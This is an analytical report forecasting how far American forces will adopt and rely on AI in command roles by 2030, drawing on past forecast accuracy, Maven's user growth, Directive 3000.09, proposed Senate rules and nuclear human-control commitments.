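Forecasts of which military technologies will exist have been fairly accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 predictions for 2020 from works published around the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about command and control averaged 0.81 and those about sensors 0.95, but those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged only 0.50. In an earlier review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of the others were. The review suggested that forecasters did better on computing because it was already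 getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so they only had to extend the trend.

These scores are weak evidence of adoption. A prediction counted as true if a prototype had passed its tests in any country, a company offered the product for sale, or any force used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armed forces had fielded each technology, because fielding often has to wait for a war. Kott is also one of the two Army specialists who judged that three decades of work on intelligent tools for commanders had achieved little. The two findings are compatible, since a tool can pass its tests without any headquarters ever depending on it. The scores may also be too high, because one prediction was simply that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, and the study did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

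Forecasts that name a year do much worse. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. A forecast made in 2026 for 2036 would succeed if the event happened from 2033 to 2039. Even so, fewer than 40 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 per cent of longer ones.

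In 2000 Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, predicted how far 29 technologies would advance by 2020. He expected revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in nineteen. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) kept 19 of these ratings. He lowered seven of the eight "high" ratings to moderate and raised the other, robotics, to revolutionary. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. By the revised ratings, a forecaster who had predicted moderate change for everything would have been right about 24 of the 29 technologies, compared with O'Hanlon's 19, but would have missed all three revolutionary ones.

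O'Hanlon's explanation of why he underrated robotics also applies to AI in command. He looked at technologies one by one, so he missed what small, cheap computers would do inside aircraft. He also did not foresee that the wars after 2001 would give American forces strong reasons to use drones. His review overlaps with Kott and Perconti's, which took more predictions from his book than from any other source.

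O'Hanlon thinks progress in robotics, cyberattack and AI may make the years to 2040 "somewhat more revolutionary" than the previous twenty. A second paper, O'Hanlon (2018), repeats the forecasting exercise for that period. These forecasts are about how far a technology will advance, so they do little to help predict when militaries will use it in a particular command role.

### How long American programmes take

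GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes and puts the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. The auditors expect the average to rise, because several programmes have delayed interim steps without changing their final dates. The Pentagon also has a faster route meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology, and some have finished without producing anything that troops could use. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* listed the "lagging pace" of buying new technology among the problems that the year's operations had exposed.

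Twelve years would be a poor base rate for software like Maven, which reached most combatant commands in under six years. GAO's list is mostly aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites. GAO also counts from the start of a programme, whereas Maven had about 50,000 users before anyone ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record. The audit is a better guide to AI that needs new hardware, such as a drone that chooses its own targets.

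Planners' target dates cannot replace a base rate. Some early supporters of SAGE had hoped for 1954, but the first centre opened about four years later.

### Fitting a curve to Maven's users

Pentagon officials have reported over 20,000 Maven users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026. The doubling time was about six months over the first interval and eight months over the second, so growth may be slowing.

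Forecasters often describe this pattern with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the number of users in month t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and m is the month when N(t) reaches half of K. Growth is nearly exponential at first and slows as fewer people are left to join.

The easiest way to fit the curve is to divide the number of users, N, by the number of people who have yet to join, K − N. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor in every period of equal length and equals 1 when N is half the ceiling, K.

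Suppose, for illustration, that Maven will never have more than 300,000 users, mainly in headquarters and in units that handle intelligence and targets. Between January and September 2026, the ratio of users to remaining potential users rose from 50/250, or 0.2, to 100/200, or 0.5. It grew by a factor of 2.5 in eight months, so r is ln 2.5 / 8, or about 0.115 a month. At that rate, the ratio would double to 1 in ln 2 / 0.115, or about 6 months, and Maven would reach half of the assumed 300,000 users in March 2027.

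Stanley named a ceiling of 3 million to Congress, which is most of the department. With that ceiling, the ratio rose from 50/2,950 to 100/2,900, a factor of about 2.03, so r is about 0.089. The ratio is still 1/29 and would have to grow 29-fold to reach half the ceiling. That would take ln 29 / 0.089, or about 38 months, which puts the halfway point in November 2029.

| Date | Ceiling of 300,000 | Ceiling of 3 million | Reported |
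|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 22,000 | 25,000 | Over 20,000 |
| January 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| May 2026 | 72,000 | 71,000 | Over 50,000 |
| September 2026 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
| March 2027 | 150,000 | 167,000 | |
| September 2027 | 199,000 | 273,000 | |
| September 2028 | 266,000 | 675,000 | |

The data cannot show which ceiling is right, because the two curves have been almost identical so far. The first count, "over 20,000", could mean 20,000 or 25,000 users. If it was exactly 20,000, a logistic curve through all three counts has a ceiling of 200,000, and Maven already has half that many users. If it was 25,000, the number of users doubled every eight months throughout, and the counts show no sign of a ceiling. The curves separate clearly only during 2027.

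Growth may not have followed a smooth curve anyway. Stanley's figure for May 2026 is well below both curves, so either he used an old count or much of the growth came over the summer. A logistic curve suits a product that spreads from person to person at a steady rate. James Mazol, the Pentagon research official who supplied the September figure, gave that picture some support when he told Harper that people sign up once they see "the power of it". But he also linked the increase to the war with Iran, which no curve fitted to earlier months would have predicted. An order to open an account for everyone in the Army would also push the total off the curve within weeks.

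Neither curve measures reliance. The Pentagon could reach 3 million accounts while every headquarters kept its older methods, or stop at 100,000 accounts when the main targeting cells were unable to work by hand. Forecasting reliance would require the missing figures on how often officers reject Maven's proposals, and results from exercises with Maven switched off.

### Whether the old delays still apply

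The best-known argument for slow adoption is about civilian use. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, adopting those products, and reorganising to benefit from them. Better models speed up the early stages, but the later ones depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until their owners redesigned them around electric power.

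Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical uses to spread most slowly, because nobody can foresee every way a complex model will fail in real conditions. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

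A command post looks like an even harder setting, since it sees few real battles and the enemy is trying to deceive it. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so this is an extension of their argument. Plummer argues similarly about the Pentagon, saying that commercial success shows AI works where data are plentiful and mistakes waste only time or money. In one military test, marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous system, and its sensors did not detect them. Plummer also doubts that the Pentagon's old and divided computer networks can safely host advanced models.

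Three things could shorten the delays for current AI. It is general-purpose software, so a headquarters that already has permission to run one system can give it new jobs without buying another. Models also improve quickly, and a supplier can put a better one into the same system, whereas the Navy had to bring a ship into a yard to install NTDS. Fear of falling behind China, and now a war, also push officials to accept risks. Stanley told Congress that his office has cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

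Fast improvement also has a drawback. Each new model needs its own tests, as Kane and Chaudhry argue, and officers have to learn its weaknesses afresh. Rapid replacement could therefore give officers access sooner but delay the point at which they have good grounds for relying on the system, though they may rely on it before then.

The military cases only partly support the view that safety-critical uses spread slowly. A headquarters at war has fewer restraints than a hospital, where a regulator can refuse permission and an injured patient can sue. In war, waiting can also lead to deaths. Wartime pressure led the US Army to give Patriot more autonomy in 1991, and reportedly led Israel to check Lavender's targets less in 2023. In December 2025 Plummer advised the Pentagon to use AI first for analysis, logistics, training and administration, but about two months later Central Command was using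 Maven to choose targets in Iran.

The slow-diffusion argument is stronger where people cannot easily judge the output or where a headquarters would have to reorganise. Deep Green and network-centric warfare both faced those obstacles, which better models and faster contracting do not remove. The opposing argument is stronger on access, where Maven has already surpassed most earlier systems. How quickly the military comes to rely on AI probably depends more on whether the United States is fighting a large war than on the technology.

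### The rules on weapons and nuclear launch

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous testing and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military innovation who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

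Software that only gives advice falls outside the directive. According to DefenseScoop, the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. If an officer approves a target that Maven proposed, the missile that hits it still fits this definition, however briefly the officer looked at the evidence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring Maven's recommendations under the directive.

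The rules may already be changing. In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update them by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The same memorandum, NSPM-11, requires a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a forecast has to start from the 2023 text and allow for about four more reviews before the end of 2030.

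Congress may write its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but would also require that people can supervise these systems, stop them and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how each system selected its targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. These records and reports would supply some of the evidence that user counts don't. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still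 urging Congress on 22 October to put strong safeguards in the bill, which had not been settled.

Pentagon leaders can also grant exceptions to the directive. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require them to notify Congress within 30 days of granting one. A forecast for American forces may not hold for a coalition, because allies have their own rules. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three different policy formulations among Australia's partners.

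Nuclear launch has the clearest limits. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. These are political statements that no inspections verify. NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Guidance issued with that memorandum had barred the use of AI to remove people from nuclear decisions, and it is unclear how much of it survives.

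The Senate draft would put part of the commitment into law by banning the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out.

### Five roles

The stages in the table are for American forces.

| Role | Stage in late 2026 | Closest earlier case | Main rule | Event that could speed it up | Event that could slow or stop it |
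|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff analysis | Regular use | Command Post of the Future | Security and data rules | Better models on classified networks | Loss of a supplier |
| Target recommendation | Regular use; some reliance reported | NTDS off Vietnam; Lavender | Law of war; approval by an officer | A war with more targets than analysts can check | A duty to check every target against a second source |
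| Choice of a course of action | Access and early use | Deep Green | The commander's responsibility | AI plans that keep winning exercises | A costly failure of an AI plan |
| Weapon release | Delegation in air and missile defence; human approval for Maven's targets | Patriot and Aegis | Directive 3000.09 | Jamming that cuts drones off from their operators | Friendly fire; the Senate's draft rules |
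| Nuclear command | No known delegation of launch | Safeguard | Human-control commitments | Fear of a disabling first strike | A ban in law |

The probabilities that follow are rough judgements for the end of 2030. The cases are too few to calculate them.

**Staff analysis.** There is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that most American combatant commands will rely on AI to summarise intelligence and draft briefings, so heavily that they could not produce their usual daily reports on time without it. Staff can check summaries against their sources and usually correct mistakes easily, and the directive on autonomous weapons does not apply. Command Post of the Future spread widely under similar conditions. The main threat is a supplier dispute like the one that led the Pentagon to remove Claude. NSPM-11 makes removal more likely in such disputes because it directs officials to terminate contracts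 with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Most combatant commands are also likely (about 70 per cent) to come to rely on AI to recommend targets. A large war could speed this up by overwhelming analysts who now check images one at a time, as the air traffic off Vietnam overwhelmed manual plotters. A long peace would slow it, because staffs would have time to keep practising their older methods. Judging by earlier disasters, a damning official report on the strike at Minab would be more likely to lead to a new duty to verify targets than to a ban.

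**Choice of a course of action.** The chance that most combatant commands will regularly consider plans drafted by AI is about 60 per cent. The chance that they will stop drafting their own is nearer 10 per cent. Such advice is hard to check, and officers resisted it from both NTDS and Deep Green, but European Command is already working with Stanley's office on AI agents for decision-making. Commands could also come to rely on AI without anyone deciding that they should. If a busy staff edits an AI's three options instead of writing a fourth, the commander still has a choice, but all the options come from the AI.

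**Weapon release.** Aegis and Patriot crews can already let a computer fire at incoming missiles, so the open question is how far delegation will extend beyond air defence. There is about an even chance that American forces will acknowledge using in combat a weapon that selects and attacks land targets without a person approving each one. The directive permits such weapons, and they are more useful when an enemy jams radio links. The chance that the Pentagon will let Maven order strikes without human approval is much smaller, perhaps 5 per cent, because officials have repeatedly promised to require that approval and most of Maven's targets leave time for a person to decide.

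A new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, could speed up this role in particular. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. Under the memo, the services were also to receive direction on robotics career fields by 4 December. Stephen Rosen's theory, which ties military innovation to promotion paths, implies that such careers would matter a good deal, but their full effect would come long after 2030, when the first of these specialists reach senior rank. The command still needs approval from Congress, although according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes. The Senate committee's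 draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, which improves the chances of approval.

**Nuclear command.** The chance that the United States will adopt a policy of letting AI decide on a nuclear launch is well under 1 per cent. The closest American precedent is Safeguard, the 1970s missile-defence system with nuclear-armed interceptors, and even its computer needed a person's authorisation to engage. A nuclear state would most plausibly let AI make this decision because it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they responded.

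AI is much more likely to enter the work before a launch decision, such as interpreting warning data and comparing options, though secrecy may keep outsiders from confirming it. Stanley told Congress that Maven already provides a shared display for decision-makers up to the president. The human-control commitments and the Senate's proposed ban would keep the final decision with a person, but a president with only minutes to respond would have little chance to check a warning from software.
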